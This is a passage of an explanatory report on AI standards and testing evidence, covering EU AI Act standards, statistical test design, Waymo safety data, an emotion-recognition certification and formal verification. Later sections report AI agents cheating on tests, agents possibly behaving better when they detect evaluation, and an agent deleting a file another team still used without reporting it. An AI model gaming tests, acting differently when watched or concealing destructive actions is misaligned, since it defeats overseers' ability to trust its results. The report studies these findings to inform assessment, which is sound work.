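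The other reading also has support. The European Commission says the revised request covered Article 17, and CEN-CENELEC presents the standard mainly as a route to conformity with that article. The European Parliament and Council amended the Act after the Commission wrote its request, so the answer depends on the current wording of Article 40, the final Annex ZA and any restriction in Decision 2026/2274. A provider should have a lawyer compare all three before relying on the presumption in a dispute. It should also check the Official Journal from time to time, because the presumption ends if the Commission withdraws the citation.

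### The standards that are still missing

EN 18286 relies on other standards for much of its technical content. For example, it requires a risk-management system and refers to prEN 18228 for how to build one. CEN and CENELEC had aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). On 21 October 2026, the European Parliament's researchers still listed all but one of them as in development.

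| Standard | Subject | Article of the AI Act | Stage in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Published and cited |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | In development |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12–14 | In development |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | In development |
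| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | 10, together with prEN 18284 | In development |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | In development |

A provider will need both data standards, prEN 18283 and prEN 18284, to cover the Act's rules on finding and correcting bias, because the second builds on the first. Further standards will supply methods for logging and for evaluating language and computer-vision systems. The draft of EN 18286 states that not every standard in the programme will have an Annex ZA or a citation in the Official Journal, so some may be good engineering guides without giving a presumption of conformity.

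The drafts have had problems besides lateness. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all of them, according to the European Commission. The officials were mainly concerned about how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and the standards' structure and scope. A year later the Commission had no plans to write common specifications, but said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

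Providers can start without the missing standards. Clause 4.4.3 of the draft lets them combine cited harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards and their own technical solutions. It gives the example of a maker of AI-enabled fall detectors that develops a solution in-house after a thorough risk assessment. A provider that does this must document and justify its measures, with objective evidence that it meets each essential requirement. The provider gives up the presumption of conformity, but a buyer may learn more from its file because the provider has to show why its measures work.

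### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

Many companies already hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard for AI published in December 2023. The standard applies to organisations that develop, provide or use AI, and certification bodies audit companies against it. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assess risks, assess how its systems could affect individuals and society, train staff, audit itself and correct problems. An annex lists controls, such as documenting where data came from, and the organisation must justify leaving any out.

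The European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17. It found "foundational differences" in how the two texts define risk and in the purpose of their management systems. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation assesses against its own objectives. The draft of EN 18286 defines it as the probability and severity of harm, including harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

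The ranking software shows why the definition matters. The electricians whose new qualification it undervalued never learn why they heard nothing, so they don't complain, and the provider loses no customers. The risk is small when measured against the provider's commercial objectives but serious when measured by harm to the applicants. The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 should reveal the problem, but the organisation then decides how much weight to give it.

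Work done for ISO/IEC 42001 still helps a company meet Article 17, because the draft of EN 18286 adapts several of its clauses, including those on leadership, quality objectives and corrective action. A table in the draft matches the clauses of the two standards, but it lists no ISO/IEC 42001 counterpart for the strategy for regulatory compliance or for the clause on operation and control. To write the strategy, a company has to work out what the Act requires of each system. The clause on operation and control contains the rules on monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that a company meets Article 17, still less that its product meets Articles 9 to 15.

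The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is looser. It groups its recommendations under four functions:

- *Govern*: set policies and assign responsibility.
- *Map*: describe the system's context and who could be affected.
- *Measure*: analyse and track the risks.
- *Manage*: decide which risks to treat first, and treat them.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. There is no certificate for following it, so "NIST compliance" is only the seller's own claim, and a buyer should ask what the seller did under each of the framework's headings.

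A company that sells high-risk systems in the EU has the most reason to start with EN 18286. ISO/IEC 42001 suits a company whose customers in several countries want an outside certificate, and the NIST framework works well as a list of questions for a team that is just beginning. None of the three sets a numerical minimum for an AI system's performance.

### Why standards contain so few thresholds

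This is partly because EN 18286 covers every sector. A recruitment tool that misses one suitable applicant in ten may be tolerable if recruiters also read a sample of the low-ranked applications, but missing one fall in ten is much worse if the person on the floor lives alone. A single figure for each product would not be enough either, because a fall detector that raises the alarm every five minutes will catch every fall. The standard would also need a limit on false alarms, and the right balance between missed falls and false alarms depends on whether a carer is in the next room or an hour away. The provider and its customers know these circumstances better than a committee does.

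Fixed numbers also become outdated. An accuracy figure that is hard to reach when a committee starts drafting a standard could be trivial to reach by the time the standard is published. Companies may also stop improving once they reach the legal minimum.

The objection to letting providers choose the number is that the choice isn't purely technical. Suppose two providers of ranking software each test it on 400 suitable applicants. One requires 90% of them to rank in the top half and the other requires 70%, so the first accepts up to 40 suitable applicants hidden in the bottom half and the second accepts up to 120. Both meet the testing clause, because they have written down a limit, tested against it and kept the results. The second provider's software may still lack the "appropriate" accuracy that the Act requires, but an auditor who thinks so has no figure to cite.

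EU legislators left the detail to standards, and the standards committee let the provider set the limit, even though the provider saves money if the limit is low. The people affected by the errors took no part in that decision. The draft suggests consulting them, and its annex on consultation mentions setting criteria for acceptable risk. But the provider only "should consider" doing so, and the annex is informative, not binding. An example in the draft calls it "essential" to consult workers about recruitment systems, but examples in a standard aren't requirements, so a provider can skip the consultation and still conform.

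The European Commission appears to favour more precision in its criteria for the final review of the AI standards. Under these criteria, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Its requirements should also concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 fits these criteria poorly, since it devotes a clause to resources and competence and lets the provider choose the pass mark. The Commission still cited the finished standard, perhaps because Article 17 itself regulates how a company organises its work.

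The practical arguments rule out one number for all AI systems, but they are much weaker against a number for a narrow use, such as shortlisting job applicants or detecting falls at home. A committee that included employers, recruiters and trade unions could propose a minimum for shortlisting tools and revise it every few years. The draft requires the provider to document its limits but not to publish them. Until standards for narrow uses exist, a buyer should therefore ask for the limit, the reasons for it and the name of whoever approved it, and write the limit into the contract.

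### Who writes the standards

JTC 21, a committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts these clauses. National standards bodies appoint its experts. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for its November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Consumer, trade-union and small-business organisations attended, as did several non-profits. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the Commission used the meeting to press for the overdue standards.

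A month earlier, CEN and CENELEC had approved exceptional measures to speed up the work. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups made final comments. They also allowed drafts to go straight to publication after a positive vote at the public-enquiry stage, according to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*. Normally the members hold a second, formal vote after the enquiry.

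The measures could save months, but without the formal vote, national members lose their last chance to reject the finished text. The experts who are already active probably have employers who can pay for their time, which favours large companies. EN 18286 seems to have followed the normal procedure, since the iTeh catalogue records its formal vote. The measures matter more for the drafts on accuracy, data and risk, whose content is likely to be more contentious.

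### The complaint about JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the writing of AI standards. The complaint was formally about the Commission because the Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, give access to minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests.

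The group had already tried to find out who the experts worked for. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) called transparency a key principle of standard-setting. But the Commission would not release the minutes, citing data protection and copyright, as the European Ombudsman noted when opening the inquiry. When the group formally requested the affiliations, the Commission answered that it held no documents containing them.

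In February 2026 the European Commission disputed the claim of industry dominance. It cited a 2025 questionnaire by JTC 21's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. That figure is hard to interpret because the Commission's reply does not give the size of each group or make clear whether a consultant paid by AI companies counts as independent. The Commission also said it had no official statistics on the committee's make-up. The questionnaire results are behind a login, so outsiders cannot check this majority.

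Counting participants would not show who influences a standard, because influence depends on who has time to write and defend the text. The EU funds some participation by weaker groups. Its grants for standards work in all fields average €1.37 million a year for the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 for the trade-union confederation ETUC. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, has real influence as chair of the working group that produced EN 18286, although small AI companies may want light requirements as much as large ones do.

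The Commission defended industry's role by saying that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the result. It also rejected using the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to its own expert groups, because they would exclude any company that provides AI systems. That is a fair objection to excluding people with an interest, but the complaint also asked for those interests to be public, and a company can take part under its own name. The committee's code of conduct currently forbids participants who use information from outside the official minutes to reveal the speaker's identity or employer without consent.

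### Two court rulings and the Ombudsman's decision

Much of the argument depends on whether a harmonised standard is law. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Official Journal has published its reference, partly because the Commission monitors the standards organisations' work in detail. The case began when an Irish builder sued its supplier after crushed stone under a new building swelled and the floors cracked.

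In the same judgment, the Court ruled that the presumption of conformity attached to the construction standard did not bind a national court deciding whether the stone was fit for use under ordinary sales law. By that reasoning, a provider that follows every cited AI standard could probably still lose a contract dispute over software that does its job badly.

In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profits had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards that standards bodies normally sell, including some on toy safety. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people must be able to read the law that applies to them. The Commission accepts this for standards it has cited, but not for drafts, minutes or agendas. These have no legal effect, and the Commission believes releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The citation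 of EN 18286 took effect in October 2026, so by the Commission's own reasoning, anyone who wants the final text now has a strong case for getting it from the Commission without paying.

In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission's president that the Court had taken no position on the agendas, minutes or lists of participants behind a standard's text. Her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, asked for talks on whether the Commission could legally require more openness. Without those papers, a reader can see that the October 2025 draft lets the provider set the pass mark, but not who proposed this or whether anyone objected.

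Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, gave the finished standards a meaningful review and was working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the standards bodies more open, and made several suggestions. Her office's announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), led with this call for openness.

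The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, so a legal duty to publish minutes and affiliations would be more reliable. Legislators could create one in the proposed replacement for Regulation 1025/2012, but JTC 21 may have finished most of the AI standards under the present rules by the time the replacement becomes law.

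## Testing a system against a pass mark

EN 18286 lets a provider choose its own pass mark, but the provider still needs a test large enough to show that the system meets it. The ranking software placed 93% of its 400 suitable applicants in the top half, against a mark of 90%. Another sample of 400 would give a slightly different score. This uncertainty is expressed as a *95% confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method that captures the true figure in 95% of repeated tests. Here the range is about 90% to 95%, so its lower end only just clears the mark. If the software had placed 364 applicants in the top half (91%), its score would still have beaten the mark, but its true rate might be as low as 88%. A buyer should ask whether the lower end of the interval has to clear the mark, or only the score.

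### The rule of three

Some failures must be so rare that even a good test will probably contain none. Suppose a company sells an AI agent that tidies shared files, and claims that it deletes a file someone still needs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. The company tests the agent on *n* tasks, and it deletes no files that anyone still needs. What has the company shown?

1. If the agent fails a task with probability *p*, it completes the task safely with probability 1 − *p*.
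2. It completes *n* independent tasks safely with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
3. The tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean result would be a 5% fluke, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
4. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the *rule of three*, a tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A hundred trials without a failure put the limit at 3%, and 1,000 put it at 0.3%. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

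A single failure makes the test much longer. The tester then has to use the probability of *at most one* failure, (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, which falls to 5% when *np* is about 4.74.

| Failures in the test | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | about 63,000 |
| 3 | about 77,500 |

The company has to choose a row before it starts. If it plans to stop at 30,000 clean trials but carries on to 47,400 after one failure, it gives a bad agent two chances to pass. An agent that fails exactly 1 in 10,000 tasks would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Unreported repeats are worse, because in 14 attempts the same agent is more likely than not to produce at least one clean run of 30,000. An assessor should therefore ask how many times the company ran the test.

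### Where real use breaks the assumptions

The rule assumes the trials are independent. A company can produce 30,000 test tasks by writing 300 and letting software change the names and dates in each. But an agent that misunderstands one task will probably fail on all 100 versions of it, so the test is worth closer to 300 trials than 30,000. Finding no failures would then support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, not below 0.01%.

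The trials also have to match the mix of cases found in real use. The ranking software's test contained no applicants with the new electricians' qualification, and a larger test drawn from the same past applications would not have revealed the problem either.

A test result applies only to the version the company tested. After each update, the company has to repeat all the trials unless it can show that the update doesn't change the relevant behaviour. A company that updates its agent every two weeks and can't show this would need 780,000 trials a year.

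The 3/*n* limit also assumes that the checker notices every failure. If the checker misses half of them, a test with no recorded failures supports a limit of only 6/*n*. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to look for cheating in its test records. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases.

The rule doesn't apply when people search for inputs that make a system fail, because they don't choose those inputs at random. For a few narrow properties, a mathematical proof can cover every possible input, which no number of trials can do.

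### Counting miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Its benchmark was the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as a trial, the rule of three means the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and stronger claims would require much more driving.

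| Claim, with 95% confidence | Miles |
|---|---|
| Injury rate no higher than human drivers' (no injuries in the test) | 3.9 million |
| Death rate no higher than human drivers' (no deaths in the test) | 275 million |
| Death rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion |
| Death rate 20% lower than human drivers' (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion |

Driving the 275 million miles without a death would support only the claim that the cars are no more deadly than human drivers. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would probably still fail the test, because it would average 1.5 deaths over that distance and have only a 22% chance of no deaths.

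The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to RAND's figure, but RAND's figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo's miles included at least one. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park. The collision threw the rider into the path of another car, and the rider died. RAND's benchmark counts deaths regardless of who caused them. If this was the only death, Waymo's record supports an upper limit of about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, which is higher than the human rate. With one death, passing the test requires about 435 million miles.

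RAND's benchmark and Waymo's comparison also cover different roads. RAND's covers all American driving, while Waymo's covers surface streets in five urban areas with hardly any snow. When RAND's figures came out, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Thomas, 2016) added the condition that test cars must drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers. Waymo says it has too few miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths.

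The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries happen often enough to measure their rate. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 180 crashes instead of about 1,020. With this many crashes, chance could move the result by only two or three percentage points. The human figure is a bigger source of uncertainty, because people do not report every crash to the police. Waymo assumed that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raised the human rate to match. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

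The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, reached a similar conclusion after examining about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The study is not fully independent of Waymo, since it relied on the company's crash reports and on mileage that the company publishes voluntarily. Other robotaxi companies do not publish their mileage, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates.

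Smaller subsets of the data support much weaker conclusions. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths over 8.6 million miles. Human drivers, at 0.22 such crashes per million miles, would average 1.9 over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have none about 15% of the time. By the rule of three, Waymo needs about 13.6 million miles there without such a crash before it can claim to at least match human drivers on serious crashes. IIHS found a crash rate in Austin 4% higher than that of human drivers, also from a small sample.

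The 82% also depends on what counts as a failure. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo. In October 2025 a Waymo strayed onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV tried to drive around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Nothing touched the Waymo, so the comparison would exclude this crash even if it covered freeways. The human figures also leave out untouched vehicles, which makes the comparison fair, but a city worried about robotaxis that stop in the wrong place needs a different measure.

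Finally, Waymo pools the miles driven by every software version it has used. The combined record is good evidence that the service has reduced injuries so far. It is weaker evidence about the next version, and the company relies on a separate safety case to approve each release.

### An emotion-recognition system that passed

Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers, but most AI products have no such benchmark. Fresz, Brajovic and Huber report in *AI Certification* that German companies often asked for clear performance thresholds. Many of these companies use the AI Assessment Catalogue, about 160 pages of questions from the research organisation Fraunhofer, as their unofficial standard. Fresz and colleagues expect certification to rely mainly on examining how companies build their systems.

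Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, used the catalogue to certify a system of their own. They rebuilt the software behind RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam records a visitor's face. The software classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the film on the screen changes accordingly. Emotion recognition is one of the AI Act's high-risk uses. The researchers assessed two of the catalogue's six dimensions, reliability and fairness. They lacked the time to assess others that also carried medium risk.

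Their first version, a copy of the installation's original software, identified 53.88% of expressions correctly. Guessing would get about 25%. The pass mark for accuracy was 60%, so they built a larger network, added a third collection of photographs and trained it differently. The new version reached 68.19% and passed.

A visitor still has almost a one in three chance of being assigned the wrong emotion. An error matters little if it causes an odd turn in a film, but it would matter a good deal if a hospital used the software to find frightened patients. The researchers do not explain how they chose the 60% pass mark, so a reader cannot tell whether they based it on the needs of the installation.

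The two scores also come from different sets of pictures. Besides adding the third collection, the researchers removed half of the "calm" images, so the 14-point rise reflects a change in the test pictures as well as better software. The choice of pictures could also have reversed the first result. The original version scored 51.29% on one collection and 60.80% on the other, so a provider that tested only on the second would have cleared the 60% mark without improving the software.

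### The faces over 70

Accuracy varied widely between age groups, which the average did not show, and was 45.61% for people over 70. It was 69.78% for women and 66.22% for men. It was nearly 70% for faces labelled Caucasian, 67% for Asian faces and 62% for African-American ones.

Autischer and colleagues accepted this because they could not find more training pictures of old people, and because old people were not the installation's main audience. They add that the problem would have to be solved before the system could be certified for other uses. But they summarise the gaps as acceptable "across all tested categories", so someone who reads only the summary will miss this exception. They also accepted 54.89% on blurred images, because the operator can keep the picture sharp. Both exceptions depend on how the system is used, so a certificate should list them next to the 68.19%.

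The published results do not include the number of people over 70 in the test. The smallest group that could produce a score of 45.61% is 57 people with 26 correct answers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 58%. Larger groups with the same score, such as 52 correct out of 114, give a narrower interval. In every case the whole interval is below 60%, so bad luck in the choice of photographs is unlikely to explain the score.

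The figure is less certain than this calculation suggests, for two reasons. Software estimated the ages of the faces, so some people may be in the wrong group. The researchers also turned 23,630 photographs into 259,930 by adding altered copies, such as ones with darker lighting or a simulated headband. If the score for the over-70s counts those copies separately, it covers fewer people than images, and the true interval is wider.

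A system can do very badly on a small group without much effect on its average score. If 2% of the test faces were over 70, their results lowered the overall score by less than half a percentage point. A provider therefore has to look for such gaps deliberately and test enough people in each group to detect them. Measuring accuracy for one group to within five percentage points can take about 380 people. The study's five age groups, three racial categories and two sexes make 30 combinations, so testing each at that size would take more than 11,000 people. With 30 groups, one or two will also look abnormal by chance. It makes sense to choose the groups before the test, starting with those whom errors would hurt most, and to use fresh data to retest any group with poor results.

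### Confidence is not reliability

The researchers used a second measure of reliability, the software's confidence in its own answers. For each face, the software divides 100% among the four emotions, and the largest share is its confidence. They also calculated the *entropy*, which measures how evenly the software spreads its shares. The formula is −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each of the four shares. Entropy is zero if one emotion gets 100%, and ln 4, or about 1.386, if each gets 25%.

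The original version had an average confidence of about 27% and an entropy of 1.38, almost the maximum. It spread probability nearly evenly across the possible answers, even when its answer was right. The certified version had a confidence of 78.7% and an entropy of 0.53. Autischer and colleagues treat this change as evidence that the software became more dependable.

But high confidence is useful only if it is justified. A system is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 of every 100 answers given with 80% confidence are correct. The original version was right 54% of the time with 27% confidence, so its confidence was far too low. The certified version is right 68.19% of the time with 78.7% confidence, which is about ten points too high. This error is smaller but more dangerous, because an operator who steps in only when the software reports low confidence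 would step in too rarely.

The certified version's confidence is almost the same as its accuracy on its training pictures, 78.75%. This may be a coincidence, but networks are often as confident about new faces as their accuracy on the training faces would justify.

A change in the training method probably explains part of the rise in confidence. The original version was rewarded for making the right emotion's output large relative to the other three, regardless of their absolute size. Outputs of 0.1, 0, 0 and 0 would earn a perfect score, but softmax, the usual formula for turning outputs into percentages, converts them into about 27% for the right emotion and 24% for each of the others. The new training method, cross-entropy, penalises the network for giving the right emotion a low percentage, which pushes confidence up.

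Anyone could have raised the original version's confidence without training it. Multiplying the outputs in that example by 30 raises the confidence from 27% to 87% without changing the answer. A system could therefore meet a pass mark for confidence without giving better answers.

An assessor can test calibration with data the provider already has. The assessor takes, for example, all the test answers with confidence near 80% and counts how many are right. If only 65% are right, the operator should not trust a displayed confidence score of 80%.

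### How a pass can mislead

Even a large test with a sensible pass mark can give the wrong result if the system has memorised some of the questions. Suppose it has memorised 20% of them and solves 70% of the others. It scores 76% and passes a mark of 75%, although it will solve only 70% of a customer's new problems.

SWE-bench Verified, for a time the best-known test of AI programming, measures how well models fix real bugs in open-source software. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the test had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores, and many of the checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. It is therefore hard to tell whether a given model's score was too high or too low.

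Agents can also find answers during the test. NIST uses the term *solution contamination* for cases where an agent solves a task with information that the testers did not intend it to have and would not be available in the real situation. An employer can avoid both problems by testing a CV-ranking tool on its own recent applications, which the provider has never seen.

The scoring may measure the wrong thing. In many cybersecurity tests, a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text, and the scoring software checks only whether the model submits the right text. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 such tasks and audited each attempt. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. In the other passes, they cheated by, for example, looking up published solutions or reading the answer from the test's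 own files. A buyer who saw only the pass rate would overestimate the models' skill.

Kouremetis also found that behaviour depended on the wording of the instructions. The share of attempts with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed the forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure, though four models cheated more after a warning. A provider that tests its agent with such a warning therefore learns little about how the agent will behave for customers who don't include one.

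Systems may behave differently because they are being tested. An agent could notice clues, such as an obviously invented company name, and follow the rules more carefully than it would once deployed. More trials of the same kind would not reveal this. Testers can make their tasks more realistic and compare the results with logs from actual use.

### What a test of cheating found

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests on AI models. One test measures *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets credit for a task by cheating. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file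 that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The Google results are the most useful for judging process evidence. Google released one model that cheated in 8.0% of runs and another that cheated in 62.8%. A certificate for Google's quality system could cover both models in the same words, and an auditor who read the minutes of every risk meeting might find no reason to prefer one model over the other. Testers found the difference by giving the models tasks and checking how they did them.

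The exact scores are less reliable than the large differences between them. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, but repeats of one situation are not independent, and the scenarios come from only 11 software environments. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Even an agent that never cheated in 25 independent scenarios might cheat in up to 11% of similar ones. Chance cannot explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%, but it could affect the order of models with similar scores.

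Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also means a buyer cannot check how closely the scenarios resemble its own work. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

A company that wants an agent to manage its files could use the tracker to rule out the worst models. It could then write 300 varied tasks based on its own storage, run them on copies of its files and have someone check what the agent deleted. If none of the deletions were harmful, the company could be 95% confident that the agent makes a harmful deletion in fewer than 1% of such tasks. For an agent that handles 1,000 tasks a week, that could still mean up to ten harmful deletions a week, so the company would also need backups.

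## Proving properties mathematically

A provider can prove some claims instead of testing them. In *formal verification*, a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets a written *specification* for every input in a stated range. The specification has to be exact, for example "for every list of numbers, the output contains the same numbers in ascending order". The proof covers every list in the range, including any faulty case that a tester could miss after trying a million lists.

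### Why nobody has to read the proof

Proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Language models have sharply reduced that work. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to verify a cryptographic library. The library's developers had needed three people and five months for the same job. The AI system took 11.4 hours and cost $467, although it did not have to write the specifications.

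*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that an invalid proof from a language model does little harm, because a small program called a proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. People therefore need to trust the checker and the specification, not the proof's author. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the code behind Signal, the encrypted messaging app. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and the security properties, so an assessor could concentrate on those.

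### What the proofs for 123 libraries cover

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification startup Theorem published a much broader project covering 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs, which run to a billion lines according to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026).

The project started from *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of strange inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic turned the expected result of each test into a specification, and Claude tried to prove that the test program would meet it for every input. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the limits of the claim, and the right-hand column below explains what those limits exclude.

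| Part of the claim | What the proofs cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 239 test programs built from the libraries | Functions that these programs never call |
| Error | Crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks | Wrong answers that no internal check catches |
| Input | Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Computer | One thread, a fixed amount of memory, a RISC-V processor and a simplified model of Linux | Other processors, several threads, and any behaviour the model gets wrong |
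| Version | The code Claude verified, which in some cases it had first patched | Copies without the patch |

Within these limits, the result is far stronger than any test, because testing could never cover all the possible inputs under 64 MB, a number with more than 150 million digits. But an image library could pass and still open images incorrectly, for example by turning every photograph upside down.

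Anthropic's proofs apply to machine code for RISC-V processors, a limit that is easy to overlook. Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that RISC-V is simpler to model than x86, but x86 is much more common in practice. A company that runs one of the 123 libraries on an x86 server runs different machine code, which the proofs do not cover. This gap may not last, since Leip announced a proof for a complete x86 program eight days after Anthropic published.

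### A correct proof of the wrong thing

A computer can settle whether a program meets its specification, but people still have to judge whether the specification captures what they want. The programming blog kirancodes quotes a theorem about a verified compression library: for any data under 1 GB, compressing and then decompressing it returns the original. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem. The theorem also does not cover what happens when the library opens a damaged file. A user who cares about file size or damaged files needs further theorems.

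Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specifications and models of the code are now the bottleneck, because AI has made proofs easy to produce. They write for a company that sells verification, but the compression example supports their argument.

A proof can also rest on assumptions that nobody has proved. Lean, one of the main proof checkers, accepts any statement that the author declares to be an *axiom*. The Ethereum Foundation examined a claim that developers had "formally verified" part of SP1, a system for proving that RISC-V programs ran correctly. It listed the assumptions behind the claim, including that the memory was consistent and that certain lookup tables were right. A buyer who sees "formally verified" should ask for the specification, the list of axioms and the exact version of the code.

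### Proving that a network's answer stays the same

Nobody can specify exactly, in terms of pixel values, which pictures show a stop sign, so researchers who verify neural networks often prove a more limited property. A network is *locally robust* at an input *x* if it gives the same answer for every input within a distance ε of *x*. In symbols, F(*x*′) = F(*x*) whenever ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε.

An emotion-recognition system that answered "calm" for every face would be perfectly robust but inaccurate. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) therefore uses *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which it provably gives the same answer to every input within a given distance.

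One way to prove local robustness is *bound propagation*, which works out the highest and lowest values each part of the network can produce. Suppose a tiny network detects stop signs, and *x* is the change in a picture's brightness, from −1 (darker) to 1 (brighter). One unit outputs *x* and another outputs −*x*, but both replace negative numbers with zero. The final score is 1.5 minus the sum of the two outputs, and the network classifies the picture as a stop sign if the score is above zero.

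1. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1.
2. If both outputs were 1, the score would be 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This is below zero, so the bounds do not yet prove anything.
3. The two outputs cannot both be 1, so the tool splits the range in half. For brighter pictures the second unit outputs 0, and the score is at least 0.5.
4. For darker pictures the first unit outputs 0, and the score is again at least 0.5. The network answers "stop sign" across the whole range, which completes the proof.

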